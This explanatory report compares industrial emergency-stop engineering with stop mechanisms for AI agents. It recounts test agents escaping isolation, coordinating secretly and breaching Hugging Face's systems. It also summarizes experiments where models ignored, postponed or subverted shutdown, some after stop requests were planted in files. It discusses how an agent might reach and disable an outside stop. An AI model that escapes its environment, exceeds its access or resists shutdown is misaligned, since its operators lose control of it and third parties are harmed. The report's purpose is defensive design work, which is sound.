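In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of some 1,200 agents when about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Perez. Hugging Face and OpenAI each controlled only part of what had to stop.

Hugging Face could act on its own systems. SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, reports that the company closed the paths the intruder had used to run code, removed the intruder's foothold from its clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. The company also revoked credentials. Revocation can have an effect beyond a company's own computers, because a credential that Hugging Face issues and checks stops working wherever an intruder has copied it.

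Data is different because a company cannot revoke a copy that someone else has taken. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data, and described the intruder only as "an autonomous AI agent system".

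OpenAI could have ended the activity at its source, but it took another four days to recognise the agents as its own. A different company had the evidence but could not stop the agents at their source. On a factory floor, the person who sees the hazard is usually close to a button that stops it, and ISO's factors are meant to keep it that way.

The test also shows that a sensible span can be wrong. A separate stop for each agent would have covered too little, though it would have been a reasonable choice because OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, as Perez recounts. Any agent that had read the board could have taken up another's work. A safe span would have covered all 1,200 agents, including the 500 or so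 that had not joined the attack, but a designer could not have known this from the test's original design.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, Anthropic had the opposite problem, because its narrowest available stop was far too wide. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

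Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group of trusted partners, but knowing which organisations had access wouldn't have been enough, since an American company can employ foreign nationals. According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, too little time to build a nationality check.

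Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the stop's span was still much wider than the order's purpose required, because American users also lost access. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Access returned in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes:

- **26 June:** the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
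- **30 June:** the government lifted the export controls on Fable 5.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available worldwide on Anthropic's own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the model. The government had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

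By the end, the span had shrunk from two whole models to certain kinds of request. Each stage followed a division Anthropic could already enforce, by organisation, product or type of request. When the order arrived, Anthropic could not enforce a division by nationality.

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling the model. That dispute is about whether the order should have been given. Once it was in force, withdrawing the models from everyone was consistent with ISO's default, which is to stop the whole machine unless the builder has prepared something narrower. The weakness was that no narrower stop had been prepared. Congress has passed no law on how to stop an AI system, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act followed in July.

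### Declaring an agent's span beforehand

ISO's requirement to declare the span in advance carries over well to agents, because the person who presses stop has no time to investigate what it will reach. The migrating company could put a short notice beside its button saying that it stops the agent, any agents and scripts the agent has started, the agent's access to the database and payments, and refunds still waiting on the payment service. The notice should also say that the button does not stop refunds the bank has accepted or other programs that read the shared settings.

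ISO's assumption that the section is fixed and known does not carry over. The company can keep the notice accurate only by limiting what the agent may add:

- **New agents:** the agent starts them only through the harness, with credentials derived from its own. Vault, a program that issues credentials, can already cancel every token created from a revoked one.
- **Scheduled work:** the agent uses only services that can list and cancel everything scheduled by a given account.
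- **Shared files:** the agent proposes changes, and a person applies them.

These limits make the agent slower and less useful, especially when a job requires changing shared systems. The company may reasonably accept a wider and less certain span for an agent that only drafts reports than for one that sends money.

The order in which things are stopped also matters. If the only list of scheduled refunds is in the harness's memory, killing the harness first destroys the information needed to cancel them. That would break ISO's rule that one stop must not prevent another, so the company should keep the list outside the harness.

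None of these limits reliably shows what a stop covers once an agent has broken out of them, as OpenAI's agents did. The operator then depends on outsiders to notice the damage, and an intruding agent is unlikely to identify its owner. Operators can shorten the search by logging their agents' outgoing traffic, to match a victim's report to a particular run, and by publishing a contact with the authority to stop that run.

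## Keeping the stop independent of the thing it stops

People press an emergency stop when a machine is doing something wrong, so the stop has to work when part of the machine has probably failed. Machine builders therefore give the stop its own path to the motors, design that path so that a single fault can't disable it, and estimate how often it will still fail. Keeping the stop independent is harder with a software agent, because the agent may be able to interfere with the stop.

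### Two channels, monitoring and shared causes

Suppose the button at the robot cell's gate cuts the motors' current through a single contactor. Each time the contactor interrupts a heavy current, an arc heats its contacts, and eventually they may weld together. If they do, pressing the button will no longer stop the arm.

With two contactors in series, the arm stops if either opens. Engineers also duplicate the rest of the path from the button to the motors, and they call each complete path a channel. Pressing the button forces open two sets of contacts, and two circuits carry the signal to the safety controller.

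A second channel helps much less if nobody notices when the first one fails. A cell with one welded contactor still stops normally, so nobody repairs it, and the next failure disables the stop. Builders therefore give each contactor a small auxiliary contact, linked rigidly to the main ones, so the safety controller can tell whether the contactor has opened. If it hasn't, the controller blocks the next start. It also compares the two signals from the button.

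Monitoring can't help when one cause disables both channels at once. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, gives the example of two ordinary industrial controllers working in parallel, both of which could be disabled by a single overvoltage in the power supply. Two contactors from the same faulty batch could also fail together. Builders reduce these risks by separating cables, protecting the power supply and using parts of different designs.

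To illustrate the size of each effect, suppose a contactor sticks closed once in 100 years on average and somebody stops the cell every day.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the stop within 20 years |
|---|---|
| One contactor | 18% |
| Two that fail independently, no monitoring | 3% |
| Two that fail independently, checked at every stop | 0.001% |
| Two checked at every stop, with a tenth of failures hitting both | 2% |

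Monitoring makes it very unlikely that two independent contactors will both fail, because the second would have to fail within a day of the first. Causes that can disable both contactors undo nearly all of that gain. ISO 13849-1 therefore has a scored checklist of measures against such causes, and a two-channel design must score at least 65 points.

The standard sorts these structures into categories, which are unrelated to the stop categories:

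| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can disable the stop | b |
| 1 | One channel, with well-tried parts | Can disable the stop, but less often | c |
| 2 | One channel, tested at intervals | Can disable the stop until the next test | d |
| 3 | Two channels | Stop still works, though some faults stay hidden | e |
| 4 | Two channels, with thorough monitoring | Stop still works, even if undetected faults add up | e |

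The standard's risk graph sets the level a safety function needs according to how serious the injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues apply it to a paper-cutting guillotine. The blade can amputate a hand, the operator reaches under it all day, and it falls too fast to avoid, so the guillotine's safety functions need level e.

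An emergency stop is a complementary measure and by definition has no required level of its own. Hauke and colleagues conclude that ISO 13849 still applies to it, because people rely on it most when the other safeguards have failed or someone has defeated them.

### A Siemens emergency stop, worked through

Ding and colleagues compared their humanoid cell with a Siemens emergency stop, and they reproduce the figures for that stop. Siemens splits it into detection (the button), evaluation (the controller with its input and output modules) and reaction (two monitored contactors). Each part has a probability per hour of dangerous failure, meaning one that would leave the stop unable to work. The table gives these as failures per billion hours, calculated under both ISO 13849-1 and a parallel standard, IEC 62061.

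| Part | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Evaluation | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | 7.35 | 12.4 |

The values for the three parts are added because the stop needs all three to work. The controller accounts for about two thirds of the total under ISO 13849-1, with 2 for the processor and its safety communication, 1 for the input module and 2 for the output module.

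A year has 8,760 hours, so the total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour comes to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years. The performance levels, converted in the same way, are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
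| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The Siemens stop is slightly better than the range for level e requires, but level e is the highest grade, so the stop is rated level e.

The 15,500-year figure describes a large number of such stops during their service life, which the standard takes to be 20 years. It doesn't mean that any one contactor lasts that long. Over 20 years, a single cell has about a 1 in 780 chance of losing its stop, and a company with 1,000 cells can expect one such failure every 15 or 16 years.

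The figure is also less exact than it looks. IEC 62061 gives one failure in about 9,200 years for the same equipment, mainly because its figure for the contactors is five times higher. That calculation uses the cautious assumption that 10% of failures affect both channels, which probably explains most of the gap. The stop in this design reaches the top grade under either calculation.

How a designer defines the function can matter more. Hauke and colleagues describe a machine with 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives. Suppose each drive adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Counting all 50 drives gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, level d at best. But a person uses one button and stands in one place, where perhaps three drives can hurt them. Counting one button, the controller and the three drives at the worst location gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is level e. The second count better describes the risk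 to a person.

### What the figure leaves out

The calculation covers random failures of parts. Hauke and colleagues distinguish these from systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, design, manufacture or use and can be removed only by changing one of these. For example, if the specification leaves the conveyor out of the gate button's span of control, pressing the button won't stop the conveyor, however reliable the contactors are. ISO 13849-1 requires measures against systematic failures but doesn't assign them a probability.

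They may be the more common kind. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 control-system incidents for a guide first published in 1995. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the second edition, keeps the analysis, and HSE still regards its findings as valid. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary causes were:

- inadequate specification, 44%
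- changes after commissioning, 20%
- design and implementation, 15%
- operation and maintenance, 15%
- installation and commissioning, 6%

Random failure of a part isn't one of the headings. The shares are rough because the sample is old and small (44% is only 15 incidents). They still suggest that improving a stop from level d to level e may address the smaller part of the problem.

An emergency stop button can also fail unnoticed if nobody presses it. HSE's *Control systems* separates safety functions used more than once a year, which engineers rate by failures per hour, from those used less often, which they rate by the probability of failing on demand. Many emergency stops belong in the second group. The contactors in the robot cell operate every time somebody opens the gate, so the controller checks them daily, but the button's own contacts open only when somebody presses it. If each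 of its two contact sets stuck once in 100 years on average, a tenth of those faults hit both, and nobody pressed the button for ten years, it would have about a 1 in 50 chance of failing at the next press. Forced opening makes sticking much rarer than this, but the remedy is still to press the button regularly.

Valves in fluid-powered machines have the same problem. Hauke and colleagues explain that fine dirt settles in a hydraulic valve that stays in one position, and that the seals of a pneumatic valve can swell, so either valve may stick when it is needed for a stop. They suggest switching such valves regularly, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

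The arithmetic also assumes a constant failure rate. A draft ISO technical report on these calculations, ISO/DTR 13849-3, leaves users to check that this holds for their own system. The assumption suits electronics in mid-life, but not a contactor well past its rated number of operations.

### Machines that fail but do not act against their stop

All these figures depend on the assumption, which machinery engineers rarely need to state, that a machine's failures are not aimed at its stop. A faulty drive may speed the carriage up when it should brake, but it won't then weld the contactors shut. Apart from shared causes such as a fire or an overvoltage, the chance that the stop fails doesn't depend on how badly the rest of the machine is behaving, so a designer can work out the stop's failure rate without knowing what went wrong with the machine.

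People defeat safety devices, for instance by taping a gate switch down, and attackers may do so through a network. Engineers treat these cases separately from performance level, which IDEC quotes as the ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". The performance level bands count only dangerous failures. HSE's *cyber security* page covers threats from the internet, corporate networks, software upgrades and unauthorised access as a separate topic within plant safety. A stop can be rated performance level e and still be open to anyone who has the password to the safety controller.

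A software agent is a different case because it can run commands, change settings and use passwords. Even without a wish to survive, an agent trying to finish a job may treat a stop as an obstacle. Experiments would have to show whether it does.

### What models did when told to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, the largest of the 2026 tests, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

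The 63,000 tests combined 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources with six stop requests, ten positions in each recording and seven models. The requests ranged from a plain instruction to stop to an emergency halt from a human overseer and a warning that the job had nearly used up its budget. The harness also let the model check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. A reply counted as non-compliance if the model postponed the stop, refused it or went on with the task.

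Before adding the signature check, the team ran a smaller version in which each request arrived as plain text. In that version, the team also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work. Nobody with authority had issued these requests, so stopping for them was a mistake.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
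|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

With the signature check, four of the seven models complied in about 99% or more of cases in every setting. This is much better than one would expect from the more dramatic reports of models resisting shutdown. The rates for the other three depended heavily on the task, and Qwen's was 13 times higher on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench.

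Some of the remaining non-compliance comes from doubt about who sent the request. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant replies described the request as suspicious. Without the check, most models complied less often, and Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23%. Some distrust of unsigned text is justified, because Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly every genuine request but also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted false ones.

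However, 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat came after the harness had confirmed the signature. Many of the models that sent these replies wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 answered one budget warning by saying that it had to apply its fix quickly, before the budget ran out. The 18.5% of non-compliant SWE-chat replies in which the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing are less worrying.

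An operator might not have noticed a failed stop. In 77% of the non-compliant replies from runs without the check, the agent carried on working without refusing or asking for more time.

Biyani and colleagues measured a single decision after each request and blocked the commands the models proposed, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that a process would have ended. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark recordings as very likely to be tests, and the tested models may have recognised them too. The SWE-chat sessions looked more like real use. The study didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent a stop request from being sent.

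Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, ran a smaller experiment with live agents and found much worse compliance, mostly in older models. An agent logged in to a server to check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice to halt, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation, with half the trials using each method.

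None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI models from 2024, and issued about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. No agent mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. When it was in the conversation, all 20 mentioned it and still finished the task, so noticing the message wasn't enough to make them stop.

In the same setup, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Munirathinam also tested a login notice that told automated agents to keep out, and GPT-4o-mini obeyed it in all 20 trials. So a model that declines to start a job may still fail to abandon one halfway through. GPT-4o-mini's zero out of 40 shouldn't be read as a finding about today's models, since GPT-5.6-Sol, a current OpenAI model, ignored at most 0.3% of checkable requests in ShutdownMod.

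Munirathinam then moved the decision out of the model. The harness scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop if it found one. This stopped the agent in 120 of 120 trials across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the harness left the decision to the model. It did not stop the agent in any of 60 trials without a notice. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design and is an engineering check. The harness ends only the loop, so a script that the agent had already launched would keep running.

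Models can interfere with a stop as well as ignore it. Munirathinam recounts an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with more than 100,000 trials, in which several models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of trials even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. That figure is the worst case, but it is enough to rule out assuming that a model, like a machine, won't interfere with its own stop.

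### Why the message cannot be the guarantee

These results support an argument about where an agent's stop should act:

1. A stop message that the model reads takes effect only if the model responds by stopping.
2. Whether it does varies with the model, the task and the wording.
3. A guarantee has to hold when the system is behaving in ways its operator didn't expect, because that is when people need to stop it.
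4. A machine's emergency stop can give such a guarantee because it doesn't pass through the process that it stops.

The message can therefore serve as the controlled part of a stop, but only a mechanism that works whatever the model does can guarantee the stop.

Almost by definition, a stop message depends on the recipient's cooperation. Munirathinam's harness also reacts to a message, but ordinary code reads it, so the stop does not depend on the model's cooperation. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, similarly describe the industrial kill switch as "a property of the deployment environment rather than of the process itself". They tested stop messages placed in web pages that harmful agents read. Halting was probabilistic and depended strongly on the model, and no message spared legitimate agents.

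The evidence for variation comes from agents doing ordinary work for their users. Biyani and colleagues didn't test agents that had acquired harmful goals in training, and such agents might comply less. It is plausible that an agent that has gone wrong in one respect is also more likely to ignore a stop, and the argument holds as long as an operator can't rule this out.

A modern safety controller often shares hardware with the ordinary program. According to Hauke and colleagues, the most thorough separation uses different controllers and different programming systems, but builders often prefer a single programming system because it costs less. The ordinary software must then never overwrite a safety signal, and programmers may not combine safety and ordinary signals with a logical OR. If a motor ran whenever the safety program OR the ordinary program allowed it, a faulty ordinary program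 could run it during an emergency stop. With an AND, the motor runs only when both programs allow it, so the ordinary program can stop the motor but cannot override a safety stop.

The same rule is useful for agents. A payment should go out only if the agent requests it and a stop record that the agent can't edit shows no active stop. The agent and its stop can then share much of their infrastructure, as long as nothing the agent produces can substitute for permission from the stop record.

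In a category 1 stop, the ordinary drive does the braking and a separate timer cuts the power. The migration agent's stop works the same way. A message asks the agent to close its batch and record the refunds, and ten seconds later the stop program revokes its access whether or not it has replied. With a model that ignores 0.3% of stop messages, about one stop in 330 would end without this cleanup, compared with about one in nine for a model that ignores 11.7%. Access ends after ten seconds in every case, so the model's behavior affects how much happens during those ten seconds and how much the company has to clean up afterward.

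### An outside stop is software too

But the stop program runs on a computer and has its own credentials, and a capable agent may reach both. This is plausible, since agents have broken out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Munirathinam says that the harness interceptor is not a security boundary against an adversarial agent. It has no effect on an agent that acts outside the wrapped loop.

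The objection is right that independence comes in degrees, so an operator has to reassess a stop when a more capable model replaces the old one. But that is no reason to rely on a message instead. An agent needs skill and access to disable a program on another computer, but neither to ignore a message. Any agent that can defeat the outside stop could also ignore the message, so adding the outside stop can only help.

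Operators can also make it harder for an agent to reach the program that stops it. The stop program should run under a separate account, on a computer that the agent has no credentials for and never needs for its work. Independence is easier to achieve in a factory, where the final link is a pair of contactors that no program can hold closed once the safety controller has released them. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a refusal by a system that belongs to somebody else, such as a payment service rejecting a cancelled key.

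The techniques for doubling a channel carry over fairly directly. The company could revoke the agent's database login and separately block its network path to the database, so that either measure alone stops the script's changes. But if an administrator does both through the same cloud console with the same password, an outage of that console prevents both, like the overvoltage that destroys two controllers. To monitor the channel, the stop program can try to log in with the credential it just revoked. Only a rejected login confirms that the channel has opened, and regular drills find a broken channel before anyone needs it.

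### No failure rate for a model's conduct

The argument treats the model as unreliable, but nobody knows its failure rate the way engineers know a contactor's. A manufacturer can switch many identical contactors until they wear out, and the result applies to the next one from the same line because they fail for the same physical reasons. A model doesn't wear out, and how often it ignores a stop depends on what it has read. For Qwen, that rate ranged from 0.9% to 47.5% in a single study. Such a rate is specific to the model and the test, and it may change when the developer updates the model.

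Testing alone can't easily show that a model will stop reliably. If a model stops in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like those tested. Running many copies makes this worse, because 1,000 agents on the same model are likely to mishandle the same request in the same way. For the same reason, a second copy of the model monitoring the first is a poor second channel.

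The missing figure for the model is a reason not to rely on it to guarantee the stop. Under ISO 13849-1, a stop's performance level depends on the figures for all its parts, so if one part has no figure, the whole stop has no level. The humanoid has the same problem. An agent's stop can't be given a performance level today, but its operator can still measure the parts that don't involve the model, such as how often a drill succeeds in revoking a credential and how long that takes.

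The failure rates of the stop message and the outside stop can be multiplied only if the two fail independently. If the model ignores 1 stop message in 300 and the outside stop fails once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying gives a joint failure once in 300,000. That would be fair for a machine with separate channels, but an agent that ignores the message may also interfere with the outside stop in the same run. If that happened in just 1 run in 10,000, the joint failure rate would be at least 30 times the multiplied figure. Nobody knows the real rate, so the operator's best course is to keep the outside stop out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can't interfere with it whatever it tries.

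## The three-position enabling device on industrial robots

An emergency stop lets a machine run until somebody presses it, whereas a three-position enabling device lets the robot move only while the programmer inside the fence holds the switch in its middle position.

### Why people work beside a powered robot

Before the robot in the foundry cell can stack castings, a programmer has to record where each one goes. The programmer steers the gripper until its fingers just clear a casting, stores that position, and repeats this for every place on the pallet. Robot engineers call this teaching, and it can take a whole day, according to *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, a paper from the switch maker IDEC by Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues. The programmer has to work inside the fence, because nobody can judge a gap of a few millimetres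 from outside it.

Mechanics may also have to stand near a robot to find a fault, such as why its gripper drops one casting in fifty. Some put the robot on hold first, but its motors still have power. Umezaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2002), in *The Development and Evaluation of the Stop-Hold Monitor*, warn that electrical noise or a malfunction can set such a robot moving.

Programming industrial robots has a poor safety record. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites a Japanese survey from 1977, when few factories had robots, in which a third of robot injuries involved programming. Wrong movements by the robot caused half of these injuries, and faults in the machines around it caused the other half. *機能安全活用実践マニュアル* (2018), a manual from Japan's industrial accident prevention association (中央労働災害防止協会), reports about 30 accidents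 a year in Japan across all kinds of robot work. In more than half of them, a person was trapped or struck.

### What replaces the fence

ISO 12100 calls for a special control mode for work that requires people to remove a guard or switch off a protective device. *Operation of enabling switches*, a switch maker's manual page, reproduces the 2003 text, which lets hazardous parts run in that mode only while somebody continuously operates an enabling device, a hold-to-run control, or a two-hand control. On industrial robots, the enabling device works together with manual mode and reduced speed.

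#### Manual mode

The programmer first switches the robot from automatic to manual, usually with a key. The same manual page quotes the 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1, which requires a selector that people can lock or otherwise secure to prevent automatic operation. If a portable control station is in use, only that station may start motion. The programmer can then keep the key, and a colleague at the main panel can't start the cell by mistake.

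The manual page also describes a version without a key. A handheld enabling switch docks in the cell's interlock, and the machine runs automatically only while the switch is docked. A worker who takes the switch into the cell therefore prevents automatic operation.

Epson's *Precautions for Teaching and Programming* says people should change modes from outside the barriers and should restore any suspended safeguards before selecting automatic mode. The robot's pendant then displays a message telling workers to leave the area.

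#### Reduced speed

Robot standards have long limited speed in manual mode to 250 mm/s, measured at the tool centre point, which is the point on the gripper that the programmer steers. Integrators should check this figure against the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

The 250 mm/s limit gives people time to react. If somebody takes 0.3 seconds to react, the controls take another 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes at 5 m/s², an arm moving at 250 mm/s travels about 11 cm before it stops. At 2 m/s it travels 1.2 m, which is probably farther than the distance between the gripper and the programmer. Many controllers also offer a full-speed manual mode for checking a finished program, and a person who uses it from inside the fence loses most of this margin.

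*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes the risk that even a slow robot arm could fatally crush a technician against a fixed object. In this laboratory study, researchers measured how far the arm overran before people pressed a stop button, and how often they failed to respond at all.

### How the switch works

The manual page quotes the rule on enabling devices from IEC 60204-1, under which a device may allow motion in one position only. A three-position switch has these states:

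| Position | What the hand does | Contacts | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets go | Open | May not move |
| 2 | Squeezes lightly | Closed | May move |
| 3 | Squeezes hard | Open | Stops |

Epson's *Enable Switch* calls these the home, enabling and panic positions.

Suppose the programmer is holding the switch in the middle and steering the gripper towards a casting when the arm lurches sideways. If the programmer's hand opens, a spring pushes the switch back to position 1 and the robot stops. If the hand clenches, the switch goes to position 3 and the robot also stops. (The stop category depends on the robot.)

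A clenched hand soon relaxes, and the switch then passes back through the middle position. If the contacts closed again there, the robot could resume its movement while the programmer's other thumb was still on the movement key. IEC 60204-1 therefore requires that the switch not restore permission on the way back. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* describes a contact that stays off all the way from position 3 to position 1, and Epson's switch also skips the enabling position. To continue, the programmer has to let go completely and squeeze lightly again.

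#### Operating forces

IEC 60947-5-8:2020 sets force values for these switches, but the table is not in the standard's free preview. Makers' data give an idea of the range. On the smallest switch in the German supplier B-COMMAND's catalogue, *Accept Enabling Switches*, the middle position takes about 3 newtons, the weight of a 300-gram object. Half a millimetre further in, the force climbs to 15 newtons. It then falls back to 3 newtons by the end of the travel, so a hand that gets past the peak tends to press the switch all the way in.

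The peak force on the supplier's other models is between 12 and 30 newtons. Miyauchi and colleagues report that IDEC's switches take about 3 newtons to hold in the middle position and 15 or 25 newtons, depending on the model, to push past it.

If the peak force is too low, a programmer concentrating on the gripper will accidentally squeeze too hard and stop the robot, but if it is too high, a weak or badly placed grip may not get past it in an emergency. Miyauchi and colleagues say that people lose track of the switch during long sessions, so their grip tightens or loosens. They call for a light middle position and a large difference in force between positions 2 and 3. Their switches also have about 1 mm of slack, so that a slightly looser grip doesn't stop the robot.

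#### Forced opening and two contacts

If the contacts have welded together, only a spring pulls them apart when the person lets go, but a hard squeeze forces them open, as an emergency stop button does. Forcing them open takes more force than an ordinary squeeze to position 3. B-COMMAND gives at least 30 newtons for its smallest switch, twice the normal peak, and 60 newtons for a larger model with two circuits.

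Letting go has no such backup, so the switch contains two sets of contacts, and a safety relay stops the robot if their states don't match. According to IDEC, a robot safety system with an enabling switch normally has to reach performance level d with a category 3 structure, because the enabling switch replaces the gate switch and has to be as reliable.

B-COMMAND rates its switches for a million light squeezes but only 100,000 full ones. At 500 light squeezes a day, a switch would reach its rating after 2,000 working days, or about eight years. The 2020 edition of the IEC standard added a procedure for working out the switch reliability data that designers need for this kind of calculation.

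### Permitting motion without starting it

The enabling switch allows the robot to move but does not start it. According to the scope of IEC 60947-5-8, an activated switch allows machine operation "to be initiated by a separate start control". When deactivated, the switch triggers a stop and prevents a start. If squeezing the switch could start the arm, a programmer who picked up the pendant by its grip might set the arm moving before looking at the robot.

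Fukaya, Ikeda and colleagues (1993), in *Improvement of Operation Devices Suitable for Aged Workers*, express a similar idea in logic. They worked at Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety and wanted machines to move only when somebody clearly intended it. Their system needs an operation signal I′ and a confirmation signal S, and the permission signal W is

W = I′ · S

Each signal is 1 or 0, and W is 1 only when I′ and S are both 1. On a robot pendant, the movement key supplies I′ and the enabling switch supplies S, so W is 0 if the operator uses only one of them.

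However, the formula fails if the movement key sticks. I′ then stays at 1, so the next time the programmer squeezes the enabling switch, W becomes 1 and the arm moves, as if the switch were a start button. To prevent this, the controller should accept a movement key only if somebody presses it after the switch has reached the middle position.

The enabling switch also has to control the right machines. If half of the programming injuries really came from equipment around the robot, a switch that controls only the arm doesn't address those injuries. While somebody is inside the foundry cell, the belt that brings castings to the robot should either stay stopped or run only when the switch enables it.

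### Do startled people let go or clench?

A note in the 1999 edition of ANSI/RIA R15.06, the American robot standard, gives the reason for the third position. According to the note, tests have shown that the human reaction to an emergency may be "to release an object, or hold on tighter". The note doesn't identify the tests. Makers have repeated the claim since, and some state it more strongly than the standard does. B-COMMAND, for instance, writes that a person in shock either releases the switch or pushes it firmly, while the note says only that people may react in these ways.

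Miyauchi and colleagues cite this note and work at the Research Institute of Industrial Safety for the claim. That work appears to be an experiment that Fukaya and colleagues published six years before the note. The American committee may have known of it or may have had other tests in mind.

#### The Japanese experiment

The team tested 25 people, 16 of them aged 60 or over. Each stood in front of a five-axis industrial robot and held a control panel in both hands. A green button on the left or right made the arm work on that side for as long as the person held it, and a red emergency stop button sat in the middle. Everyone practised until the movements seemed routine. The researchers then asked them to carry on, and to press the red button in the unlikely event that the robot ran wild.

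A few seconds later, the arm lunged. Each person experienced one of three versions:

- The arm swept past 50 cm in front of the body.
- The arm rushed towards the body and stopped about 20 cm away.
- The arm did the same and also knocked a polystyrene block at the person.

Fukaya and colleagues report four reactions, ordered by how much danger people felt. When people felt little danger, they kept pressing the green button, which kept the robot moving. As they felt more danger, they let go of it, then pressed the red button, and finally pressed the green button harder. This last reaction was the worst because the robot kept moving. The researchers hadn't expected it and attributed it to an inborn reflex that bends the thumb. They then built a prototype three-position switch to deal with it.

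The experiment shows that some people clench, but the report doesn't say how many people had each of the four reactions. If only one person in 25 clenched, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. Only about eight people experienced each version of the lunge. The buttons were also under the thumb, whereas people hold many enabling switches with their fingers or the whole hand.

The report gives the rushing arm's speed as 1,000 metres per second, surely a misprint for millimetres per second. The corrected speed is four times the manual-mode limit of 250 mm/s. People near a robot moving at that limit would probably feel less threatened, and the people who felt least threatened in this experiment kept pressing.

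#### Related experiments

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction*, measured grip with a sensor in the handle of a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the arm. People steered the exoskeleton to move a laser dot along a path, as if they were blasting a surface with grit. When the exoskeleton occasionally pulled the dot off course, their grip tightened about 0.2 seconds before they pushed back, which suggests a reflex. When people chose to change course themselves, they pushed about 0.3 seconds before their grip tightened.

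This is only partial evidence for clenching. The exoskeleton's handle moved in the person's hand, and people automatically tighten their grip on something that starts to slip. A pendant doesn't move when the robot lurches, so the same reflex may not occur. The study also doesn't report how many people took part.

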